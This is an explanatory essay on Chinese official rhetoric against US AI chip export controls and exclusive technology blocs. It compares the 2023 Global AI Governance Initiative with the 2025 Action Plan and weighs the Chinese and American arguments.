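# Chinese official rhetoric against technological hegemony and exclusive AI blocs

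## Who speaks for China on AI, and what are they arguing against?

Since 2023 the Chinese government has argued that the United States and its partners are holding other countries back in artificial intelligence. Chinese officials call this technological hegemony, meaning that a state uses its lead in technology to dominate others and keep them behind. They also criticize exclusive blocs, groups of states that share technology or rule-making among their members and shut others out. The argument appears in two official texts. Xi Jinping, China's president and party leader, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative) on 18 October 2023, and the government published the Global AI Governance Action Plan (the Action Plan) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025.

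Chinese officials mainly argue against American rules on who may buy, and lately who may rent, the chips that train the most capable AI systems. Efforts to restrain frontier AI (the most capable general systems at a given time) may become a second target. Some researchers and company leaders want states to slow or stop its development, and in September 2026 Beijing used the same argument against American calls for a slowdown. It would presumably respond the same way to a Western proposal to stop outright.

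### Why chips matter, and how export controls work

To train an AI model, a developer feeds it a very large amount of data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, a little at a time, until its predictions improve. This is almost all multiplication and addition, and a frontier model takes more than ten trillion trillion (10^25) such operations. One Nvidia H100, a leading American AI chip of 2023, would need more than three centuries to do that many, even at full speed. Developers therefore link tens of thousands of chips and run them together for months. The links matter nearly as much as the chips, because a chip does nothing while it waits for data. Once the model is finished, the developer needs more chips to run it for users.

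A developer with worse chips can make up some of the difference by using more of them, but this takes more electricity, money and engineering time. A chip shortage therefore hinders developers without necessarily stopping them. Chips are still a convenient point of control because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs the H200, a later version of the H100, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it.

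Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers, or require a licence for it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them. A seller first checks whether the product is on the control list, which for chips depends mostly on measured performance, and then considers the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If any of these triggers a licence requirement, the seller applies to BIS. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" the application has a real chance of approval. BIS also keeps a blacklist of companies called the Entity List.

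American export rules still apply to a product after it leaves the United States. A Malaysian company that resells a controlled chip needs American permission. In many cases, so does a foreign factory that builds chips with American tools or designs. This reach is a large part of what Chinese officials object to.

### American chip policy from 2019 to the end of 2026

- May 2019: the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company, on the Entity List. The measure hit one firm and its affiliates.
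- October 2022: BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and of the equipment for making them, to China as a whole.
- 17 October 2023: BIS tightened the limits. Nvidia had answered the 2022 rules with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips, and the new thresholds caught both. BIS also barred sales in third countries to companies with headquarters in China.
- May 2025: the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to license AI chips worldwide, before it took effect.
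- December 2025 and January 2026: President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS replaced the presumption of denial for that class of chip with case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS extended the controls to rented computing power.

Xi announced the Initiative the day after the 2023 tightening of controls, as International Business Times reported at the time. The 2022 controls are more likely to have prompted it, because he announced it at the Belt and Road Forum, whose date was set well in advance, and governments rarely write such texts overnight.

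Washington allowed only limited H200 sales to China. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and a 25% tariff applied as they passed through the country. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* places the H200 two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin family, and Washington never agreed to sell China the generation in between.

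Renting had been the larger loophole. The 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters, but it did not specify whether the ban covered a data centre in Malaysia that sold computing time to such a company. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in nearby countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented overseas chips supplied 24% of China's AI computing power, as reported in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

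The November 2026 rule requires suppliers to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles, and the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to apply. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, though the rule exempts some chips, including those that serve social media and other commercial uses. The rule's legal basis is disputable: WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing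 computing capacity as a service.

Nvidia's direct sales to China of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping these chips, and gave no reason. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, drawing on Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. At the end of 2026, American rules keep the newest chips from Chinese companies and are closing the rental route, while the Chinese government limits the older chips that Washington will license.

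### Which Chinese voices carry authority

Much of what Western readers see reported as "China says" comes from people who do not speak for China. Specialists judge a statement's authority by the body that issues it, whichever outlet prints it. Swaine (2018), in *Chinese Views of Foreign Policy in the 19th Party Congress*, ranks government and party statements highest, followed by foreign ministry statements, remarks by the ministry's spokespeople and its daily press briefings. He classes signed articles as non-authoritative, even in the party's own newspapers.

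The table adapts that scheme to the sources that matter for AI.

| Voice | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches; party and government texts, including the Initiative and the Action Plan | The settled line, which lower officials repeat | What leaders privately believe, or would concede in a negotiation |
| Ministry statements and spokespeople | The official response to a particular event, threats included | Whether the leadership will carry out the threat |
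| People's Daily editorials and commentator articles; Xinhua when it transmits official texts | The line the party wants its members to absorb | Any commitment to a foreign government |
| Signed commentary in Xinhua, China Daily and Global Times | Themes that the authorities permit or encourage | Policy |
| Scholars quoted by state media | The range of permitted debate | Who in government agrees with them |

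Some of these rankings are rough. A spokesperson's answer at a briefing ranks above an unsigned People's Daily editorial here because it usually deals with a specific American measure, but the editorial represents the party's Central Committee and may well carry more weight. Swaine's list also leaves out the commerce ministry, which does most of the talking about chips. By the same principle, its spokespeople belong beside those of the foreign ministry. Specialists have not settled where to rank Zhong Sheng, a People's Daily pen name that sounds like "voice of the centre". Swaine called such articles non-authoritative in 2018, but "quasi-authoritative" in a 2021 essay on Chinese views of American decline. They are best read as a strong hint of the official position.

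Global Times is the most troublesome source because it publishes quickly and its fierce language is easy to quote. It belongs to People's Daily but is a commercial paper and does not represent its parent. It is still useful. In The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss says that early pieces of this kind indicate domestic pressure on the government, though the government is allowing that pressure to exist. A story that later disappears shows the limit of what the censors will accept.

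Global Times also prints official statements, which remain authoritative when they appear there. On 17 November 2026, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that Washington had "abused export controls" and threatened countermeasures if it persisted. Global Times reported the remarks in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry had used almost the same phrase in June, as reported in Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), which suggests that this is fixed official wording rather than one official's angry reaction.

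Chinese rhetoric tends to soften at higher levels of authority. *Occidental Fall*, by Czin and Matthias, compares statements about American decline at each level. State media and commentators described the Biden administration's moves abroad as symptoms of "hegemonic decay". Leaders did not go that far, although Foreign Minister Wang Yi did call American export controls and tariffs "hegemonic bullying". Officials therefore do accuse the United States of hegemony over chips, but much of the more colourful language around that accusation is unofficial.

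The same week in November shows why it is unwise to rely on one level alone. Two days after the ministry's threat, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and said that disagreements the two sides could not resolve at once "should be managed constructively". NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* took this as a veiled reference to the new curbs. The ministry's threat pointed to retaliation, but Xi's remark on its own could have made the matter seem minor. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that on 1 December the ministry again objected to the American restrictions, saying they aimed to suppress China's AI development. Most likely, the grievance is settled policy and Xi did not want it to spoil his relations with Trump.

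Even the top row of the table can miss what leaders tell the party, which can differ from what they tell foreigners. Outsiders may learn of it years later or never. In 2023 Xi told new members of the Central Committee that the East was rising and the West declining, but the party journal Qiushi did not publish the speech until January 2025.

### What a halt is, and what would make it Western-led

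A halt is an agreed stop to building AI systems beyond a set limit of capability or training scale, with less capable AI still allowed. Hospitals could keep using their existing software, and companies could keep selling products below the limit. A slowdown deliberately reduces the pace of frontier development without stopping it, for example through longer testing before a release or a delay to the next large training run. One company can slow down by itself, but a halt requires someone to define the limit and some way to catch those who cross it.

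Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a detailed halt proposal in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses human abilities. The agreement would cap the computation in a training run and ban some lines of research. Inspectors would verify the cap by tracking AI chips and checking what their owners do with them.

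Whether such a halt counts as Western-led depends on who drafts the rules, who joins first and who enforces them. Americans wrote the institute's proposal, but the United States and China would jointly lead the coalition, so little besides its authorship is Western. A halt would be Western-led on all three counts if Washington and its allies agreed on a limit among themselves, opened the text for others to sign, and refused chips to any country that stayed out.

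Mixed cases are more likely than either, and enforcement is probably the hardest part to share. Even if every state helped draft the treaty, the United States would still have the most leverage over the supply of chips. BIS already claims a say over which customers a Malaysian data centre may serve. If a halt relied on US chip controls, Beijing could call it American whatever the treaty said about equality.

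### Whether the argument is right, and whether Beijing means it

These two questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether the controls and groupings of the United States and its partners hold other countries back, and whether they are meant to. The evidence is in the rules and their effects. BIS says that the new rule protects national security, but BIS (2026), the press release for the rule, ends with a standing description of the agency's mission that also includes "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". A Chinese official could quote that line in support of China's argument, but it does not show that the security reasons are false.

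The second question is whether Chinese officials believe what they say, and would accept the same principles when these work against China's interests. The evidence is China's conduct, which is often ambiguous. For example, if Beijing only wanted more computing power for its companies, it would have let in the H200s in Hong Kong. Keeping them out could mean that its complaint about being denied chips is partly for show. It could equally mean that Beijing sincerely expects Washington to cut off supply one day and would rather its companies learned to do without.

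Whether the Chinese objection is correct and whether Beijing is sincere in making it are separate questions, and both matter to anyone drafting a halt. If the objection is correct, the draft needs changing whatever Beijing's motives are, but if it is insincere, changing the draft may not persuade Beijing to join.

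## What do the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan say?

The Initiative has three introductory paragraphs and eleven one-paragraph proposals. Most of the proposals are uncontroversial and cover matters such as privacy, bias, ethics reviews and the use of AI against climate change. Two sentences in the fourth proposal object to blocs and export controls, without naming any country. The Action Plan is longer, with thirteen numbered points, but it omits those two sentences. Chinese leaders kept making the complaint in spoken remarks, and Premier Li Qiang did so on the day the Action Plan was released.

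Neither document contains the word "hegemony", in English or in Chinese, or the phrase "small yard, high fence". Chinese officials use both terms in speeches and press briefings. The second is an American description of strict controls on a few technologies, which Chinese officials repeat as an accusation.

### An equal right to develop AI

The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opens its fourth proposal by stating that all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI", regardless of their size, strength or social system. "Social system" probably matters most to Beijing, because it means that a government's politics, including one-party rule, would be no reason to deny it AI.

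It is unclear what a right to develop AI would require of other countries. It might only mean that nobody may interfere while a country builds its own AI. An American refusal to sell chips would then be unhelpful but arguably not a violation. On a stronger reading, countries that have the technology owe some of it to those that lack it. The Initiative's next sentence leans towards this reading, calling on the world to share AI knowledge and release AI technologies "under open-source terms", meaning licences that let anyone use, alter and pass on the software. The Initiative does not specify which technologies it means or whether they include chips.

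Two sentences of complaint follow. One opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. Its likely targets include bodies whose members must share political values, such as the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which mostly rich countries launched in 2020. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* that the partnership's founders built it around human rights and shared democratic values. The drafters treat a political test for entry and holding back outsiders' AI development as a single offence, though either can occur without the other.

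The other sentence opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that create barriers and disrupt the global AI supply chain. United Nations resolutions use "unilateral coercive measures" for sanctions and similar economic pressure that states apply without the Security Council's authority. American chip controls fit the phrase if refusing to sell something is a form of coercion. Washington would say it is protecting its own security. "Technological monopolies" is an even looser term and could describe Nvidia's position in the chip market, though the objection is to using a monopoly to shut others out, more than to having one.

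China's foreign ministry summarized the Initiative on the day Xi announced it. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) lists opposition to exclusive groups among the "core components", but not monopolies, coercive measures or open source. This is weak evidence, since any summary omits something, but the ministry evidently did not think it should lead with export controls.

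### What the Chinese wording adds

The Chinese original, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, is more harshly worded than the English version. It opposes "maliciously" (恶意) obstructing other countries' AI development and "maliciously" cutting off the global supply chain. The English version drops both adverbs and replaces "cutting off" with "disrupting". The English "barriers" are "development barriers" in Chinese, which ties them to a poor country's right to grow richer.

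The word "maliciously" makes the accusation harsher but also narrower. Read literally, the Chinese sentence does not cover a government that restricts exports out of real fear for its security, because that government is not acting from malice. The same reading would excuse any restrictions that Beijing imposes for its own security reasons.

Other differences are smaller. The Chinese text states that all countries have the equal right, while the English says they "should have" it. The English also "call[s] for" open-source release, which the Chinese only encourages (鼓励). The English version is therefore somewhat less accusatory and somewhat more generous than the Chinese.

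The most telling difference between the English and Chinese versions is in the second proposal, on sovereignty. The English version opposes using "AI technologies" to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs, while the Chinese version opposes using *superiority* in AI technology (技术优势) for these purposes. The Chinese wording comes very close to a charge of technological hegemony without using the term. Both versions are official, so a Chinese diplomat could rely on either.

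### Human control, consensus and the United Nations

The Initiative includes substantive safety proposals. Its fifth proposal asks for a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk, with stricter management for riskier systems. It also asks "R&D entities", the companies and laboratories that build AI, to ensure that it "always remains under human control". The proposal does not require governments to stop developers who fail to do this, and it does not define control. Some readers would be satisfied if a person could switch a system off, while others would want proof, before anyone builds a more capable system, that it will do as it is told. A separate proposal asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent about military AI.

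The 2023 Initiative calls for "wide participation and consensus-based decision-making". The Chinese term, 协商一致, is the one the United Nations uses for adopting a text without a vote because nobody objects. Under such a rule no state can be outvoted, so China could block rules written by a Western majority, and the United States could block rules it disliked. The Initiative also says countries should proceed gradually and with full respect for differences in national policy, which makes quick or uniform rules even less likely.

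In the last proposal, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". This commits Beijing only to supporting discussions, and leaves open whether the institution would inspect laboratories, set binding limits or publish reports. China also asks for more representation for developing countries and for "equal rules for all countries", a phrase that could matter in a negotiation because equal rules can be strict.

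### The Action Plan's thirteen points

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) reads more like a programme of work. Its introduction gives six principles: AI for good, national sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness, and open cooperation. Its thirteen points overlap a good deal and are easier to follow by theme than in order.

Several of the Action Plan's points promote the use of AI. Point 1 calls on governments, companies and researchers to speed up digital infrastructure and spread AI worldwide. Point 3 lists industries for adoption, from manufacturing and farming to health care, and point 9 calls for public services to adopt AI first, with regular safety assessments. The plan borrows the phrase "AI Plus" from a Chinese domestic programme for putting AI into the ordinary economy. An analysis in Just Security, an American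 law and policy journal, describes the plan as part of a Chinese strategy that prioritises broad adoption.

Point 4 of the 2025 Action Plan calls for clean electricity, networks, computing power and data centres, with help for the Global South (loosely, developing countries). Point 7 calls for common standards on AI's energy and water use, and includes low-power chips as an environmental measure. The plan mentions computing power more than once, but no point mentions that some countries cannot buy the best chips.

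Openness is a theme of points 2, 5 and 6 of the 2025 Action Plan. Point 2 calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", an exact translation of the Chinese (降低和消除技术壁垒). The 2023 Initiative attributed such barriers to monopolies and coercive measures, but the Action Plan doesn't say what causes them or who creates them. The term therefore covers patents, incompatible file formats and high prices as well as export licences.

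Point 5 of the Action Plan encourages cross-border open-source communities and calls for the open sharing of technical documentation, including documentation for APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. It also adds conditions that are not in the Initiative. Platforms should be "secure" and "reliable", communities should follow safety guidelines and a compliance system, and the open flow covers "non-sensitive technology resources" (非敏感技术资源). The Action Plan does not define "sensitive" or specify who decides, though presumably each government does. American officials could accept that clause without changing their export rules, since they already say that they restrict only sensitive technology.

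Points 8 and 10 cover safety and standards. The plan relies on existing standards bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union, and calls for risk assessments, tiered management, emergency response and ways to trace how people use AI services. Much of this develops the Initiative's fifth proposal, but the plan reduces the Initiative's sentence about keeping AI under human control to the word "controllability" and omits the clause on military restraint.

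The remaining points are about institutions and aid. Point 11 names the UN as "the main channel" and calls for the early launch of a UN scientific panel on AI and a UN dialogue among governments. Point 12 calls on leading AI countries to help developing ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and data. Point 13 encourages companies, think tanks and researchers in different countries to keep talking to one another. None of the thirteen points mentions WAICO, the organization Li proposed the same day.

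The official English translation again departs from the Chinese in places. It calls AI "an international public good", while the Chinese says only that AI can be one. Sinocism, an independent newsletter on China, translates the phrase as "can also serve as". The distinction can matter in argument, because a country that withholds an existing public good is keeping something from everyone, whereas governments would still have to agree to treat a potential one that way. Points 8 and 10 of the Chinese text call for consensus (共识) on standards and on a safety framework, which the official translation weakens to "common understanding" and "widely recognized". The plan does not use 协商一致, the Initiative's stricter term for consensus decisions.

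| | Initiative, October 2023 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal rights** | Equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI, whatever their social system | No equal-rights clause; asks for help so that developing countries can gain access to AI |
| **Blocs and controls** | Opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others, and barriers made through monopolies and unilateral coercive measures | No mention of groups, monopolies or coercive measures; "reduce and remove technology barriers" |
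| **Openness** | Share AI knowledge and release technologies under open-source terms, with no stated exception | Open-source platforms with safety and compliance rules; open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources" |
| **Safety** | Testing by level of risk; developers keep AI under human control; prudence in military use | Risk assessment, tiered management, emergency response, traceability; nothing on military use |
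| **Institutions** | Consensus-based decisions; UN discussions on a new body to govern AI | UN as main channel; early start for the UN scientific panel and dialogue |

The Initiative uses "we oppose" or "we also oppose" four times and the Action Plan never does, which is a crude measure of the change in tone. The Action Plan also drops the equal-rights clause, a change that is easier to miss but may matter as much. The Initiative presented developing countries as having a right that others might be violating, while the Action Plan presents them as having a need that richer countries, including China, can help to meet.

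### Li Qiang's speech on the same day

Li, who ranks second to Xi, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, where the Action Plan was released. He said that a few countries and companies held the key resources and capabilities, and warned that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would turn AI into "an exclusive game" for them, in the Bloomberg translation published by TechCentral. According to Reuters (2025), he said the difficulties included an insufficient supply of AI chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent. He named no country, and neither document does. Sobhan (2025), in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, reported the remarks alongside Washington's chip restrictions and President Trump's announcement days earlier of lighter AI regulation.

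Li brought back most of what the Action Plan lacked. "Monopoly" comes from the Initiative, "controls and restrictions" is a plainer term for its coercive measures, and "exclusive game" recalls its mention of exclusive groups. He also restored the principle of human control. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) reports that he insisted technology must remain a tool that humans harness and control.

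Xinhua's English report, though, leaves out the monopoly warning, as does China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Both focus on cooperation, consensus and help for the Global South. Bloomberg put the accusation in its headline, but anyone who followed the launch through Chinese state media in English could have missed it.

The launch in Shanghai does not fit well with Czin and Matthias's finding that rhetoric softens at higher ranks. The premier's speech was harsher than the government text, though the two kinds of document carry about the same authority. On this subject, the kind of document seems to matter as well as the rank of the person behind it.

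### Why the later text is milder

One explanation is diplomacy towards developing countries. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the Initiative has been interpreted both as an attempt to give the Global South a framework and as a reply to Western-led initiatives aimed at China. Around 40 states took part in the Initiative's workshops, most of them from the Global South, though Beijing did not publish a full list. Many governments want both Chinese and American data centres and training, and they can attend a conference on cooperation more comfortably if its final document attacks nobody.

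Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, give some numerical support for the appeal to developing countries. They scored fifteen AI governance texts and bodies on how far each emphasizes certain principles, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each principle. They then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety, so totals could range from −2 to +3. The Initiative scored +1.5, and the European Union's AI Act scored −2. WAICO, judged from its founding statement of July 2025, scored +2. The scores rest on the coders' judgement, and half a point is a small difference. The index also leaves out complaints about other states, so it does not measure how these softened between the two Chinese texts. It does show that both years' proposals were aimed at governments that care more about catching up than about Western standards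 on rights.

Chinese commentators stress development too. Liu (2025), in *A new paradigm*, puts alignment with development goals at the centre of the plan's six principles, although the plan simply lists it third. The commentary, which China Daily (2025) also ran on a regional site, describes the plan as "jointly initiated by China and global partners", but the published text names no partners or signatories. China Daily's news report says the conference "adopted" the plan, while Reuters wrote that China released it, which seems more accurate.

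Other analysts compare the Chinese plan with the AI action plan the White House had issued a few days earlier. CADE's *China unveils Global AI Governance Action Plan two days after US strategy* puts the timing in its headline. Internet Policy Review's *From innovation to deployment*, an opinion piece, contrasts an American emphasis on innovation and semiconductor dominance with a Chinese emphasis on deployment and social benefit. A second analysis in Just Security contrasts the American move away from regulation with China's call for shared standards and a safety framework. Because the American plan is about winning, a mild text about sharing makes China look reasonable by comparison, and an attack on the United States would have undermined that impression.

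The two sentences had already disappeared a year earlier, so the contrast with Trump's plan, though certainly useful to Beijing, cannot explain their removal. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), issued at the July 2024 conference in Shanghai, retains equal rights for all countries, "without any form of discrimination", and calls on countries to "avoid technical barriers". It does not mention exclusive groups or coercive measures. Joe Biden was still president then, and there was no Trump plan to contrast with. China's September 2024 plan for building up AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries also lacks such sentences. The milder wording was therefore already normal in documents that invite other countries to join in something.

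The remaining explanation, which fits the record best, is that China uses polite language in texts that seek partners and leaves the accusation to its leaders. Beijing has not withdrawn the 2023 sentences on groups and coercive measures. In November 2025 China (2025) sent the Initiative, with those sentences intact, and the Action Plan together to the United Nations Commission on Science and Technology for Development, in both languages. It could easily have sent only the newer text if it regretted the earlier wording.

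The pattern returned at the following year's conference, in July 2026. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, interpreted this as a rebuke of Washington's curbs on sharing technology. The same day, Chinese ministries issued another action plan, which Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) summarized under practical headings such as data, computing power and talent. When Xi listed what China had done for global AI governance, he began with the Initiative and did not mention the 2025 Action Plan. The Initiative is probably still the better guide to Beijing's objections to American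 policy.

Conference organizers, ministry drafters and speechwriters have different audiences and could have produced this pattern without being told to, so it doesn't prove that anyone planned it.

### What the texts oblige anyone to do

Neither document is a treaty, and nothing in either is binding. They have no signatures, deadlines, budget or penalties, and their verbs are "should", "call on", "encourage" and "support". The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) describes the plan as practical steps to implement the Initiative, but the plan gives no way to check whether a country has taken them. Guey and colleagues gave the Initiative one point out of five for institutional machinery such as a charter, a secretariat and voting rules, and gave the EU's AI Act all five.

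Beijing made its countable promises outside the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan. The September 2024 plan promised ten AI workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. In his 2026 speech, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. These promises are modest, but outsiders can check whether China keeps them.

The texts are non-binding but still have some force, because others can quote China's own statement that every country has an equal right to AI back to it. How much force depends on how clear the wording is, and the drafters left plenty of room for interpretation. For example, Point 6 of the Action Plan asks for the "lawful, orderly and free flow of data". Governments can cite "free" to support moving data across borders, or "lawful" and "orderly" to justify keeping it at home.

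The main clauses can also be used to support different policies. "Equal rights" could rule out chip controls that single out Chinese companies, but it could also support a strict cap on computing power that applied to American and Chinese companies alike. Officials could quote the sentence on human control to support limits on frontier AI, or the one on the right to develop to oppose them. Respect for national sovereignty would let a government refuse foreign inspectors, but neither text stops it from inviting them.

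## Does the Chinese case against "small yard, high fence" hold?

The Chinese case against American technology controls combines five claims, some much stronger than others. The controls have clearly expanded, as Chinese officials say, and have affected countries that have no dispute with Washington. The claim that the controls do not work is mostly wrong so far, and it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that they are holding China back.

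### From American slogan to Chinese accusation

"Small yard, high fence" started as advice to control fewer technologies. Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, American researchers on Chinese technology policy, usually get the credit for it because of a 2018 essay, reprinted by Majalla as *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*. The yard is the set of technologies that a government protects, and the fence is the trade and investment rules around it. According to *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the yard was supposed to contain only a narrow set of advanced technologies with military uses. In *Emily Kilcrease, Senior Fellow at CNAS, speaks to USSC's Economic Security*, Kilcrease adds that the original idea was to stay one or two generations ahead of China. Within that margin, Washington could allow most civilian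 trade.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the phrase "small yard, high fence" famous. In his April 2023 speech at the Brookings Institution, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (Sullivan, 2023), he described the chip controls as "tailored measures" and denied that they were a "technology blockade", which was Beijing's term. When he returned eighteen months later for Brookings' *Jake Sullivan on the US International Economic Agenda* (2024), the moderator introduced "small yard, high fence" as a famous phrase.

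Chinese officials kept the metaphor but ignored the word "small". By the Chinese account of their meeting in Lima in November 2024, Xi told Biden that a major country should not pursue small yards and high fences. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said at his annual press conference in March 2025 that such fences could not hold back innovation. In 2026 the ministries often made the same charge in other words. On 16 July the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian opposed "imposing technological blockades", using the term Sullivan had rejected three years earlier (Global Times, *China opposes drawing ideological lines, imposing technological blockades in AI development*, 2026). State media still use the original metaphor. *Walls and wiring* (Zhang, 2026), a China Daily opinion piece, contrasts the American yard with an AI ecosystem that China has supposedly opened to all.

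A small yard was arguably the best offer Beijing was going to get. The South China Morning Post's *China's only friend from bitter US may be 'small yard, high fence'* (2024) made this point about Sullivan's visit to Beijing that year, arguing that full decoupling, a general break in trade, would be far worse.

### The Chinese case in its own terms

1. Security is a pretext for keeping a commercial lead. In October 2026 Washington told its federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. The commerce ministry blamed "so-called national security concerns" and accused Washington of suppressing Chinese companies, as reported in Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).
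2. The yard keeps growing. The standard official phrase is that Washington "overstretches" the concept of national security. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 17 November 2026 that it had done so repeatedly, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026).
3. The controls break supply chains and trade rules. In the same answer Guo called the new rule on rented computing power "economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", which means applying American law to people outside the United States.
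4. The controls deny developing countries their chance. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said in June that AI should not belong to major countries and called for a "non-discriminatory" environment, as reported in Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026).
5. The controls fail, and only make China replace American products sooner. This claim is most confident in the press. Global Times' *Will US export controls 'slow down' China's AI development?*, an editorial of December 2026, argues that tighter restrictions speed up the switch to domestic chips.

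### The American reply

The same advanced AI chip can train a customer-service chatbot one month and a system that picks targets out of satellite images the next. A buyer's promise of civilian use gives little assurance, because American inspectors cannot monitor Chinese data centres and a 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to support state intelligence work. Washington therefore controls chips by their performance and the buyer's home country, which inevitably restricts many harmless customers. BIS has given military reasons throughout. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, its release for the October 2023 rules, cites Chinese military modernization, and *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) cites the next generation of weapon systems.

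Beijing evidently agrees that frontier AI is a security matter. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people who said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos, a cybersecurity model from the American company Anthropic, could exploit software vulnerabilities and that Washington might use it against China. If that fear is justified, Washington has reason to worry about China having an equivalent model.

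Another reply to the Chinese case is that buyers have evaded the controls. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that China has built several large computing clusters with smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington never agreed to sell. Renting chips was apparently legal but had the same effect. National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as Chinese demand moved abroad. When buyers get around a rule on this scale, one would expect a government that was serious about it to tighten it.

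American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation. The developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which is cheaper than building the same abilities independently. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its Claude models and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. OpenAI made similar accusations against people linked to Moonshot. Moonshot has said that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes in architecture. The accusers are competitors, and outsiders cannot easily verify who was responsible. If the accusations are even partly right, some of the progress Beijing presents as homegrown depended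 on American models.

### Is security a pretext?

American officials have said openly that they want to stay ahead. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), delivered three weeks before the first chip controls, Sullivan said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. This abandoned the limited lead that Kilcrease describes as the original idea of the small yard. Sullivan also recommended the export controls on Russia as a way to "impose costs on adversaries", which sounds more like punishment than protection.

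This does not make security a pretext, because a government that sincerely feared Chinese weapons would also want a large lead in the chips behind them. The range of the 2022 speech is more damaging. Sullivan called leadership in each of three families of technology (computing, biotechnology and clean energy) a "national security imperative". "Overstretching" is a fair description of that passage, because if solar panels and batteries qualify, the same argument could apply to most industries.

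Commercial motives are easier to find in later statements. In January 2025, the White House said that its plan to license AI chips worldwide would strengthen national security and the economy, and that the world's AI should run "on American rails", as quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Biden Bashed Over AI Diffusion Policy*.

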